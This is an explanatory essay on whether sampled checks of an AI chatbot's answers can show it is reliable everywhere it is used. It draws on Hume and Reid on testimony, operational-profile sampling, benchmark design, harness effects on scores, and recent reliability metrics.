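# Can sampled checks show that an AI system is reliable everywhere it is used?

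## Reports, facts and the question of general reliability

Chatbots and other general-purpose AI systems answer questions on far more subjects than anyone has checked, and people keep using them after the checking ends. A user who trusts such a system is therefore usually relying on an inference from answers that someone else checked. Philosophers have debated the same inference since the eighteenth century in connection with human testimony, by which they mean anything a person learns from what someone else tells them. Engineers face it when they ask what a run of failure-free tests proves about a program. Both want to know whether comparing a sample of outputs with the facts can show that a source is generally reliable, when nobody had good reason to think so beforehand.

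Suppose testers put 300 questions to a chatbot: dates in European history, school chemistry, the income-tax rules of one country. They look up every answer, and every answer is right. A user then asks whether a painkiller that vets prescribe for dogs is safe for a ferret with kidney disease. Nobody has checked the chatbot on that question or on anything much like it. The answer comes back in the same fluent prose as the other 300, and the user, who has heard about the test, is inclined to believe it. Spelled out, the reasoning runs like this:

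1. The chatbot's 300 checked answers matched the facts.
2. So the chatbot is generally reliable.
3. So its answer about the ferret is probably true.

A *report* is any output that can be true or false, or any task result that can be right or wrong. The *ground truth* is the facts a tester checks a report against, or the best available record of them, which in the example means reference books and a tax code. The *deployment range* covers all the kinds of question, task, user and circumstance in which people use the system, over the whole period of its use. The *failure rate* is the probability that a report drawn at random from a stated range is wrong. The range has to be stated because the same chatbot might rarely fail on school chemistry and often fail on ferrets. A *global reliability argument* is an inference from checked reports to the conclusion that a source is reliable in general.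 In the example, it is the inference from the 300 matches to the claim about the chatbot as a whole, and it is the only basis the ferret's owner has for trusting the chatbot.

### Hume and Reid

The classic source for this reasoning is the section on miracles in the *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume held that reports have no necessary connection to the facts they describe. In his view, we believe witnesses only because we have observed their truthfulness and "the usual conformity of facts to the reports of witnesses". He thought the strength of our belief should depend on the balance of past instances. A hundred instances against fifty leave the matter doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. Hume was willing to call wholly uniform experience a proof, and by that standard 300 right answers out of 300 would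 look like a very good record.

Hume considered more than the number of matches. He let the strength of the evidence vary with the kind of report and the kind of thing reported. He asked whether the authority of historians on the battle of Pharsalia gives every kind of testimony equal authority in every case, and he plainly thought it does not. He also observed that we know from experience that people have fairly tenacious memories, tend towards the truth and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. We therefore already know a good deal about witnesses when we meet a new one. The testers in the example have their 300 matches but no comparable knowledge of what sort of thing produced them.

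Scholars disagree about whether Hume meant to rest all trust in testimony on past observation. O'Brien once shared this usual reading but abandons it in *Humeanism and the Epistemology of Testimony*. On his account, miracle stories call for an audit that ordinary reports do not need, and Hume's earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* treats belief in recorded history as trust by default. The debate still takes its labels from the usual reading, which is the position that matters for the argument about sampled checks, whether or not Hume held it.

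Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that trust comes before experience, in a 1764 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets beside one of Hume's. Reid argued that if we learned to trust others by reasoning from experience, our trust would grow as our reason and experience grew. In fact, small children trust the most, and experience makes them more cautious. He concluded that nature disposes us to believe what people tell us and disposes speakers to tell the truth. These dispositions match, which Reid credited to God, and the match makes it reasonable to trust people by default. This trust doesn't depend on a good record, though, as O'Brien explains, a bad record can remove it.

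Reid had a more general reason for doubting that checking could come first, which Derek Brookes explains in the introduction to his edition of Reid's *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense*. Any evidence that our senses are reliable has to reach us through the senses. Someone might argue instead that a good Creator would not have given us deceptive faculties, but that argument relies on reasoning, which is also a faculty. If we may trust reasoning before anyone has vindicated it, we may trust the senses on the same terms. Reid was writing there about perception and reasoning, not testimony, but his argument suggests that no one can check a source from nothing, because the checker is always trusting something already.

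### Three views of testimony

C. A. J. Coady named the two sides reductionism and anti-reductionism in 1973. Elizabeth Fricker later divided the reductionists into global and local, which makes three positions.

*Global reductionism* is the view that a person is justified in believing a report only if they have independent reasons to think testimony is generally reliable. Those reasons must ultimately come from their own perception, memory and inference, not from more testimony. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a friend who says he got a puppy. The global reductionist believes him because most people tend to say true things.

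Under *local reductionism*, the hearer also needs independent reasons, but only for trusting this speaker on this occasion, not for trusting testimony in general. It is enough that the friend has been right about his pets before, which the hearer can find out by going to look.

*Non-reductionism* is the view that one may believe a report unless there is reason to doubt it. On this view, a traveller may accept a stranger's directions without knowing how reliable the stranger has been. Some defenders add that the hearer must stay alert for signs that something is wrong.

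There are three standard objections to the global view. First, confirming that testimony is reliable seems to require relying on other testimony, which is circular. Second, no one has the time or access to confirm more than a small part of the facts that testimony covers. Third, testimony covers subjects as different as quantum mechanics and the speaker's taste in music, so a single verdict on its reliability may mean very little. O'Brien quotes Axel Gelfert's judgement that most contributors to the debate regard global reductionism as a non-starter.

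The subject is of more than historical interest because a test result for a general-purpose AI system invites much the same argument, that testers checked a sample and found it right, so users may trust the source on every subject. The argument resembles a local reductionist's case for trusting one speaker in that it concerns one system and not all of humanity, but the ordinary inference from a speaker's record is narrower. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs that inference as resting on past reliability about "things like p", where p is the statement in question. The friend's record on pets, for example, supports his word about a puppy. Dates, chemistry and income tax do not seem to be things like the safety of a painkiller for a ferret, and the claim of general reliability is meant to connect the two.

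### What a prior general check would be

The argument would be much stronger if it did not have to start from the sample. A *prior general check* consists of reasons to think the source is generally reliable. These reasons are available before anyone examines the sample and do not depend on it. Such a check could take several forms.

One ground for believing that a system is generally reliable is a proof from its design. Engineers can show from the circuit of a pocket calculator that it adds correctly for every pair of numbers it accepts, so they need trial sums only to catch a damaged unit. Another is a long record of the same kind of system. People can trust a new mercury thermometer because a great many earlier ones were accurate and its makers know that it works in the same way. A third is certification by an independent body, which counts only if the body has grounds for confidence separate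 from the checks already made. If it just put the same 300 questions to the chatbot, its certificate would add no evidence.

Where such a check exists, the sample only has to confirm that this particular specimen is in working order, but without one, the sample is the only evidence for the entire claim.

A new general-purpose AI system usually lacks a design proof, because such a proof needs a precise statement of what counts as a correct output, and nobody has written one for every question a user might ask. Developers train a large language model (the kind of program behind a chatbot) to predict the next word in a vast body of text, and it answers using the statistical patterns it learned rather than rules they wrote. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues point out in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the model's complexity makes it hard to explain why it gives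 a particular response to a question.

They see the same difficulty with certificates. For most instruments, some expert understands how the instrument works and can assure everyone else that it is working correctly. They argue that no expert can take that responsibility for all of a chatbot's answers. A specialist can judge whether a particular answer in her field is correct, and people who study language models can give broad guidance on when errors are likely, but neither can vouch for the chatbot as a whole. They draw on the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod, who called this an "epistemic responsibility gap".

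A new system has no long record of its own. Its predecessor's record helps only to the extent that the two share whatever made the predecessor reliable, and without an account of what that was, nobody is well placed to judge whether they do. Passing examinations does not make up for the missing record, because an examination is another sample of checked reports. Heersmink and colleagues grant that OpenAI's GPT-4 model outperformed most human candidates on legal and medical examinations, but they cite critics who expect a model to be reliable only on subjects that its training data cover amply. Users could not see what those data contained.

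Heersmink and colleagues were writing about the chatbots of 2023, and their examples of error are now dated. Their point about vouching depends much less on how often a chatbot errs. Even if a system were right almost every time, there might be nobody who had grounds to expect that before looking at its answers. They also thought this gap might close through research that tries to read a network's internal workings directly. Not all AI systems have the gap. A system that returns only mathematical proofs verified by a separate, trusted program comes with something very like a design guarantee.

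### Testifier or instrument

A debate about testimony may not apply to chatbots. In *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, Freiman (2024) traces the common view that only persons testify to three assumptions. A testifier must intend to convey something, must be open to assessment as rational and responsible, and must be someone it is appropriate to trust, where trust means more than the reliance one places on a bridge. Machines meet none of these conditions. Freiman and Boaz Miller had earlier suggested the term "quasi-testimony" for what machines produce. Freiman now proposes "AI-testimony" for statements that an AI system generates without direct human involvement and that a user receives much as she would from a person. Heersmink and colleagues treat chatbots as instruments whose outputs look like testimony but are not. The danger is that users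 will believe these outputs because they sound fluent and confident, as they might believe a person.

The problem of general reliability remains however this question is answered. Even Fricker, who calls automated railway announcements "fake testimony", allows that a passenger who discovers that a machine is speaking need not lose her grounds for believing it. Instruments also need calibrating. Someone compares a thermometer's readings with known temperatures and then relies on it where no comparison is possible, which is the same three-step inference. The thermometer is an easier case because its maker knows that the liquid expands steadily between the fixed points, so a few comparisons can cover the scale. No one knows a comparable law that would let checks on an AI system's answers about income tax show that its answers about ferrets are reliable.

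An AI source is in some ways easier to test than human testimony in general. Human testimony comes from billions of speakers, while a chatbot is, at any given time, one system that testers can sample directly. But copies of that system do not corroborate one another as separate witnesses do. If a thousand users get the same answer, it may be a single mistake repeated to all of them.

Testers can also repeat or reword a question more often than a human witness would tolerate. Even a few repetitions can be informative. Heersmink and colleagues asked ChatGPT in March 2023 when Leonardo painted the *Mona Lisa*, and they record two answers from that month, 1802 and 1815. Both cannot be right, so a tester can tell that at least one is wrong without looking up the date. Agreement would have shown less, since a system can repeat the same error.

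Testing an AI system is harder because it doesn't share a human background with the tester. Fricker's adult hearer knows a great deal about people and can watch a speaker for nervousness or confusion. She can also use one thing a person knows to guess what else he is likely to know, or at least whether he would admit the limits of his knowledge. For example, a vet who had never treated a ferret would probably say so. The chatbots that Heersmink and colleagues describe gave wrong answers as confidently as right ones, and their success in exams did not imply what it would for a human candidate.

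Finally, developers often replace or alter these systems, sometimes without changing the name. When one of the same researchers asked about the *Mona Lisa* again in July 2023, ChatGPT answered 1502, a year off the date the paper treats as correct. The researchers guessed that feedback from users had corrected the answer. A record of ChatGPT's accuracy compiled in March might therefore no longer have described the system people were using in July.

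## What the claim of general reliability says

Step 2 of the argument claims that the chatbot is generally reliable. This claim is neither true nor false until someone specifies four things: the system, the range of questions and tasks, the measure of success, and the threshold that counts as good enough. Specifying the system includes giving its version, because ChatGPT kept its name between March and July 2023 while its answer about the *Mona Lisa* changed. Two people who specify these four things differently can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether a chatbot is reliable.

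### The system

People usually use a language model through a *harness*, or scaffold, which is the software that gives the model its task, stores what it did earlier and connects it to tools such as a web browser. Changing the harness can matter as much as changing the model.

A large effect of this kind appeared on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) made up of unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to work out by playing. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, published both scores on the same day in September 2026. The Standard harness carried forward the notes that the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations,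 so the model could reuse earlier work. Testing with the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000 for the Standard harness.

The amount of reasoning mattered less than the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, but 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Press reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the comparable figure for Astra was 62.7%. Sol's score had also tripled in July when OpenAI changed two harness settings, according to the company's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

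Small faults in a harness can matter just as much. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* describes an audit of one of its own scaffolds. The agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools) failed every task involving an Excel file because a piece of imported software was missing. A tester who looked only at the results might have concluded that the model couldn't read spreadsheets.

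A test result therefore applies to a model in a particular harness with particular settings. The ferret's owner needs to know how reliable the chatbot is as she uses it, with or without web search. A high score for the same model in a laboratory's own harness is only indirect evidence of that reliability.

### The range

"Generally reliable" can mean reliable on average over actual use or reliable in every domain. The average depends on the *operational profile*, which is the probability of each kind of input in actual use. If domain *d* makes up a share *w*<sub>d</sub> of use and the system's accuracy there is *a*<sub>d</sub>, the average accuracy is the sum of *w*<sub>d</sub> × *a*<sub>d</sub> over all domains.

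Suppose that 90% of the questions people ask a chatbot are everyday ones, which it answers with 99% accuracy, and 10% are specialised ones, which it answers with 59% accuracy. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.59 = 0.95. If more specialists start using the chatbot, so that half the questions are specialised, the average falls to 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79. The failure rate more than quadruples, from 5% to 21%, although the chatbot's accuracy on each kind of question has not changed.

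A guarantee for every domain would not have changed, because it depends on accuracy in the weakest domain, not on how often people use the chatbot there. By that standard, the chatbot was at 59% throughout. The two readings can differ even more, since a chatbot can average 95% while getting every answer wrong in a domain that makes up 5% of use. The average would be correct, but it would not help a user whose questions all fall in that domain.

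Developers who want to predict how many complaints they will get need to know the system's average reliability. Someone with a single question about a ferret needs something closer to a guarantee that the system is reliable in every domain. The strength of that guarantee depends on how domains are defined. If veterinary medicine is one domain, good answers about dogs can make up for bad ones about ferrets, but if each question is its own domain, the system has to answer every question correctly.

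Epistemologists call this difficulty the *generality problem*. It arises for reliabilism, a theory associated above all with Alvin Goldman, which holds that whether a belief is justified or counts as knowledge depends on how reliable the process that produced it is. The process behind any one belief can be classified in many ways, and its reliability may differ from one classification to another. *Unreliable Testimony* gives two examples. Fricker may be reliable at adding small numbers but unreliable at adding long columns of very large ones, so "addition" is too broad a category for judging a particular sum. She also imagines a mechanic who tells her only truths about her car but is wildly wrong about driving directions. Whether her belief about the engine comes from a reliable source depends on whether the source is defined as the mechanic talking about cars or the mechanic talking about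 any subject.

The answer about the ferret likewise belongs to many classes, including all of the chatbot's answers, its answers to medical questions, its answers about drugs for animals and its answers about ferrets with kidney disease. The failure rate may be 1% in the widest class and 40% in the narrowest.

Fricker reports that some philosophers think the problem has no convincing general solution. Reliabilists need one because their theory has to yield a verdict on each belief. Testers can avoid the problem by stipulating a range and measuring the failure rate over it, but it returns when a user has to decide which of several measured rates to apply to her question. A wide class usually contains plenty of checked answers, but most are to questions unlike hers, and the class that fits her question best may contain none. She then needs some further reason to think that competence carries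 over from one class to another.

### The measure

The failure rate, the obvious measure of reliability, doesn't capture how easily a right answer might have been wrong. Fricker distinguishes a good track record from what she calls modal reliability. On her definition, a true belief is reliably formed if the person could not easily have reached a similar but false belief by the same method. A method with an excellent record can fail this test. For instance, a chatbot might correctly answer a question that it would have answered wrongly if the user had typed it in a hurry.

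Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system will perform its function without failure for a specified period under specified conditions. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody can yet apply this definition to AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, so it is unclear what counts as a failure. It may also meet any web page or instruction, so it has no fixed operational profile, and the software and data around it keep changing. The paper therefore offers working measures taken from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields, without claiming to redefine reliability.

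Their twelve metrics, each on a scale from 0 to 1, cover four dimensions of reliability. *Consistency* means behaving the same way when a task is repeated. *Robustness* means maintaining performance when conditions change. *Predictability* means giving confidence estimates that users can use to anticipate failure. *Safety*, in their narrow sense, means limiting the harm when something goes wrong.

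| Dimension | Metric | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Trajectory (distribution) | Whether the runs use the same mix of actions |
| | Trajectory (sequence) | Whether the runs take their actions in the same order |
| | Resource | How steady cost, time and similar quantities are |
| Robustness | Fault | Accuracy when tools time out or return errors, relative to normal |
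| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats and tool interfaces change, relative to normal |
| | Prompt | Accuracy when the instructions have new wording, relative to normal |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes carry higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | Calibration and discrimination together |
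| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks with no breach of the rules |
| | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when they occur |

Outcome consistency is the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at a given task. The formula comes from the variance of a pass-or-fail result, *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2*p* − 1)². With five runs per task, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time or fails every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. Two agents can therefore have the same 60% accuracy and very different consistency. An agent that always solves the same 60% of tasks scores 1, and its owner can find out which tasks not to give it. An agent that solves every task in three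 runs out of five scores 0.04.

The Brier score compares an agent's confidence with its results. After each task the agent states a confidence *c* between 0 and 1, and the result *y* is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is 1 minus the average of (*c* − *y*)². Suppose an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and always states a confidence of 0.7. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is the same for every task, so users can't use it to tell which results to distrust. It scores 0.79. If it stated 0.95 for its successes and 0.3 for its failures, it would score 0.97.

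Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score, using only the Brier score for predictability. They report safety separately because including it in the average could hide a rare catastrophe. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random and changed the format of the data. They used another language model to judge whether the agents had broken any rules, and they acknowledge that this method has its own reliability problems.

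Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability over the 24 months of model releases. On the Princeton dashboard, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% across the 15 agents, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another run. They handled broken tools well, but several did noticeably worse when the instructions were reworded. Calibration improved in recent models, but on GAIA they became no better at telling their successes from their failures. Agents broke rules less often over time, and their most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

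These results also depend on how the researchers built their measures. Their preprint used a faulty formula that gave zero for outcome consistency on any task where the five runs did not all agree, and they corrected it after readers pointed out the mistake. The size of the lag is hard to judge because accuracy and reliability are scored on different scales. An agent that fails every task gets full marks for outcome consistency, so the reliability score starts well above zero. The least accurate agent on the dashboard failed 83.3% of tasks and the most accurate failed 20.0%, about a quarter as many. The most accurate agent's shortfall in reliability was about half the other's, at 0.15 compared with 0.31. Reliability still lags behind accuracy on this comparison, but by less than the raw figures suggest.

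Newer models have not closed the gap so far. The preprint covered models released up to January 2026. The final version adds GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, which are all noticeably more accurate than earlier models. On GAIA, however, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The final version stops at May 2026 and does not include GPT-6 Astra. It also uses only two benchmarks, with one harness for each.

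A sample of single answers marked right or wrong can provide evidence about the failure rate, but it cannot measure consistency, robustness or predictability, which require repeated runs, altered conditions and statements of confidence, respectively. A chatbot could give the 300 right answers in the example and still get many of the same questions wrong on a second attempt. Whether such inconsistency matters depends on the use. Rabanser and colleagues note that a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be very consistent but not very useful.

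### The threshold

In everyday speech, people call a source reliable without saying how often it has to be right. Estimates from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, show how much this can matter. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task that the model can complete with a given probability, where length means the time a skilled person would need. In *tdko's Shortform*, a forum user relays METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5 on an earlier set of tasks. The horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore shortened the horizon by a factor of more than five.

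The estimates are uncertain, and METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) identifies the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty. When METR revised its task set in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the 50% horizon rose by 55% for GPT-5 and by 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. *Impact of modelling assumptions* also found that reasonable changes to the statistical model mostly lower recent 50% horizons and often raise 80% horizons, which would narrow the gap between them. Longer tasks are also not always harder. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* observed that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded at a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but at about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours.

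Even 80% would be far too low for many purposes. The right threshold depends on what is at stake. Suppose acting on a right answer brings a gain *G*, acting on a wrong one brings a loss *L*, and doing nothing brings neither. If the answer is right with probability *p*, acting on it is worthwhile on average when *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *L*/(*G* + *L*). The answer therefore has to be right more than 50% of the time if the loss equals the gain, and more than 99% of the time if the loss is 99 times the gain. So a student looking for essay topics and the owner of a sick ferret could reasonably disagree about whether the same chatbot is reliable enough.

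Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest in *New Paper* that when AI agents act without supervision and the stakes are high, accuracy would need to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% before the other dimensions stopped mattering. With so few failures, it would matter less whether users could predict them. Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Higher thresholds also require more evidence, since a sample that comfortably supports a claim of 95% accuracy may provide almost no evidence for 99.999%.

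### Whether a truth ratio makes sense

People commonly understand reliability as a truth ratio, the share of a source's outputs that are true. In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) argues that it would make no sense to state one for a chatbot without qualification. A ratio for ChatGPT would imply nothing about Gemini. Chatbots also change between major updates, and when one stops giving an answer that drew public ridicule, it may have improved in general, or someone may have patched only that answer. Even at a single moment, accuracy varies with the topic and with subtle differences in how the user words the question. Magnus concludes that whether to believe a chatbot is not a question to settle by statistics alone.

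He is right about unqualified accuracy figures. "Chatbots are 95% accurate" has no definite meaning, and "ChatGPT is 95% accurate" is only slightly better. Fricker likewise rejects any single figure for the reliability of human testimony.

But variation alone does not make a qualified figure meaningless. Death rates from a disease vary with age, country and year, so epidemiologists state the age group, country and year. Testers can do the same for a chatbot by specifying the version, the harness, and a set of questions in which each wording has a stated probability of coming up. Each wording has some chance of producing a wrong answer, and the failure rate over the set is the average of those chances, weighted by how likely each wording is to come up. That average exists however much the chances differ. Testers can also measure sensitivity to wording, as Rabanser and colleagues did by rewording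 their tasks.

Wide variation makes an average less useful, as the chatbot with 99% and 59% accuracy showed, which is a good reason to publish results by domain as well. Magnus's objection also still largely holds in practice, because an ordinary user often can't tell which version is answering her, and perhaps nobody knows the operational profile of a system that accepts any question.

The problem is worse for the global reliability argument, because every qualification that makes the figure's meaning more definite also makes the figure less general. The ferret's owner could use a claim that the current version of the chatbot, with its search tool switched on, gives harmful answers to fewer than one in a thousand questions about medicines for small pets, however owners phrase them. That claim is definite enough to be true or false, but none of the testers' 300 answers falls within its range.

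## Choosing which outputs to check

Testers can check only a tiny share of the answers a chatbot gives. Critics of global reductionism object that people, too, can check only a tiny share of what others tell them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reply by the philosopher James Van Cleve. He has confirmed that the Grand Canyon and the Taj Mahal exist, and thousands of times he has found beer in the fridge or a restroom down the hall where someone told him to look. In his view, what matters is "the proportion of checks taken that have had positive results", not the share of all reports that he has checked. By that standard, 300 right answers out of 300 checked is a perfect record, even if the chatbot has given a billion other answers.

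### Random and convenient samples

Van Cleve's reply works if the checks are a random sample, in which every report has the same chance of selection. Any given wrong report is then as likely to be checked as any given right one, so the share of wrong reports in the sample tends towards the share in the whole range. A random sample of 300 reports is almost as informative about a billion reports as about a million, which is why pollsters don't need a bigger sample for a bigger country.

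But Van Cleve looked in the fridge because he wanted a beer and the fridge was nearby, so his checks were not a random sample. The things that made the report easy to check also made it likely to be true, since the speaker had probably just seen the beer, had no reason to lie and would soon have been found out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites Jennifer Lackey, who points out that people who testify about Greece 2,500 years ago are very different from people who testify about ordinary objects in the next room. Confirming reports from the second group is therefore only weak evidence that the first group is reliable.

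Suppose a share *s* of a source's reports are easy to check and have a failure rate of *f*<sub>e</sub>, while the rest have a failure rate of *f*<sub>h</sub>. Someone who checks only the easy reports will estimate the failure rate as *f*<sub>e</sub>. The true rate is *s* × *f*<sub>e</sub> + (1 − *s*) × *f*<sub>h</sub>, so the estimate is too low by (1 − *s*) × (*f*<sub>h</sub> − *f*<sub>e</sub>). If 20% of reports are easy, with a failure rate of 1%, and the others fail 11% of the time, the true rate is 9% and the estimate is 8 percentage points too low. Checking more of the easy reports would not reduce this error, because it doesn't depend on the number of checks.

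Tomoji Shogenji, also discussed in the encyclopedia, offers reductionists a broader set of checks. People constantly act on what others have told them, and each time events turn out as expected, they gain a little more evidence that testimony is credible, even if they weren't trying to test it. These unplanned checks match what people rely on more closely than deliberate tests do, but they catch only errors with visible effects. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe finds out when they eat the dish, but they may never find out that it gave them the wrong date for a painting. A developer who judges a chatbot by its users' complaints will likewise miss the errors that users don't notice.

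### Sampling from an operational profile

Software engineers deal with convenient samples by drawing their tests from the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as images into categories) will misclassify an input drawn at random from the profile. The general procedure has five steps:

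1. List the kinds of input.
2. Estimate how often each kind occurs in use.
3. Draw inputs at random within each kind.
4. Draw extra inputs of the kinds that are rare but costly to get wrong.
5. Reweight the results so that each kind counts in proportion to its share of use.

Suppose testers can check 1,000 of a chatbot's answers. Sampling questions in proportion to use would give them only about ten of a type that makes up 1% of use, so they draw 300 of that type instead.

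| Kind of question | Share of use | Questions drawn | Wrong answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday facts | 90% | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Tax and law | 9% | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Medicines for animals | 1% | 300 | 60 | 20% |

The chatbot got 73 of the 1,000 questions wrong, but 7.3% is far above its failure rate in use because the testers deliberately drew so many questions of the kind it most often gets wrong. Weighting each kind's failure rate by its share of use gives 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 3% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.4%. The extra questions also give the testers a usable failure rate for animal medicines, which the ferret's owner needs.

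This kind of testing is well established for conventional software, but Dong and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that had explicitly used an operational profile to test machine-learning components. Both aimed to make testing more efficient through better sampling, and one used clues about which inputs a model was likely to misclassify while keeping the accuracy estimate unbiased.

Every step is harder for a general-purpose chatbot. A program that classifies road signs handles a limited set of signs, but a chatbot accepts any text, so there is no natural list of the kinds of input, and testers will never draw a kind they failed to list. The messages that testers would sample at random are in private logs, as are the frequencies of each kind. To oversample, testers must know in advance which kinds are rare and which could cause serious harm if answered wrongly, but a question about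 a ferret's kidneys may look like any other question about a pet.

Reweighting works only if the shares stay the same, but users adapt to the answers they get. Someone who gets good answers about her dog may start asking about her ferret, and the old weights then give the wrong overall failure rate even if the chatbot has not changed.

### What people use chatbots for

Several recent studies provide parts of a profile. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) has the largest sample, about 1.1 million conversations drawn at random from OpenAI's own records from May 2024 to mid-2025. The researchers took one message from each conversation and had language models classify it, so that no person read it. Nearly 80% of use fell into three categories, Practical Guidance, Seeking Information and Writing. Only 4.2% of messages concerned computer programming.

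The random sample excluded deleted conversations and users who were logged out, were on business or education plans, gave their age as under 18, or had opted out of sharing messages for training. A deleted conversation about an illness, for example, may well include questions unlike the average one.

Profiles also differ between products. Chatterji and colleagues contrast their 4.2% for programming with an earlier finding of 33% among work-related conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They attribute the gap partly to different users and partly to the narrower set of conversations in the Claude study. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026) reports that almost 60% of prompts to Microsoft's assistant for office workers are requests for information or for improvements to existing content, while a little over 2% are informal chat and entertainment. A failure rate weighted for one of these products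 could be badly wrong for another, even if both ran on the same model.

What people use a single product for can also change quickly. Between June 2024 and June 2025, the work-related share of ChatGPT messages fell from 47% to 27%, while total messages rose from 451 million to more than 2.6 billion a day. Chatterji and colleagues found that the shift came mainly from existing users changing how they used ChatGPT, and less from new users with different habits.

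Broad categories leave out much of what a tester needs to know. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in another paper called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, who were paid to export their complete ChatGPT histories. They applied OpenAI's categories and also used a program to group the conversations without preset categories. The second method revealed uses that the first had merged under general headings, including health questions in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan, and religious questions in Nigeria and Pakistan. They point out that OpenAI's Practical Guidance category doesn't separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice. A chatbot that is excellent at answering one kind could be poor at answering the other.

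Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that the share of ChatGPT conversations in which users mainly expressed views or feelings grew from a few percent to roughly a fifth or more in each of the four countries over about three years. But all the participants did paid online tasks through one crowdsourcing platform, and two-thirds were men. The researchers call this a convenience sample and don't claim that it represents those countries.

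Together these studies provide rough weights for a few dozen topics. The weights show that a test of only history, chemistry and tax questions would poorly match how people use ChatGPT. But the third step requires actual questions to draw from at random, and the weights are only percentages. The categories are also based on subject and purpose, while a reliability test needs groups within which the chatbot fails at a similar rate.

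### How benchmarks compare

Most published test results come from benchmarks, and few benchmarks resemble a sample from an operational profile. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how researchers build benchmarks. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445, which 29 experts then examined. The review focused on construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

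Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 7.0% used only random sampling. The designers sampled from sets of tasks they had defined themselves, which might not match what users ask. Over half of the benchmarks used at least some targeted sampling, in which designers choose items to cover a range of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on convenience sampling, which uses data that is easy to obtain. The review's figures for how many relied on it partly are inconsistent, so the total that used it could be 27% or about 39%. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

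Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger with AIME, an American mathematics competition whose questions are often used in benchmarks. Contestants may not use calculators, so the question writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's success on these questions therefore doesn't predict its success with larger numbers.

The percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers only conference papers up to 2024, so it leaves out newer benchmarks and developers' private tests.

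An unrepresentative benchmark can still be useful. Dong and colleagues distinguish tests that assess reliability from tests meant to find faults. A tester looking for faults should choose the inputs most likely to reveal them, and a designer who wants to rank strong models needs questions that some of them will get wrong. Such benchmarks can easily make a system look less reliable than it is in ordinary use, so a low score, like a high one, isn't a direct estimate of the failure rate in use.

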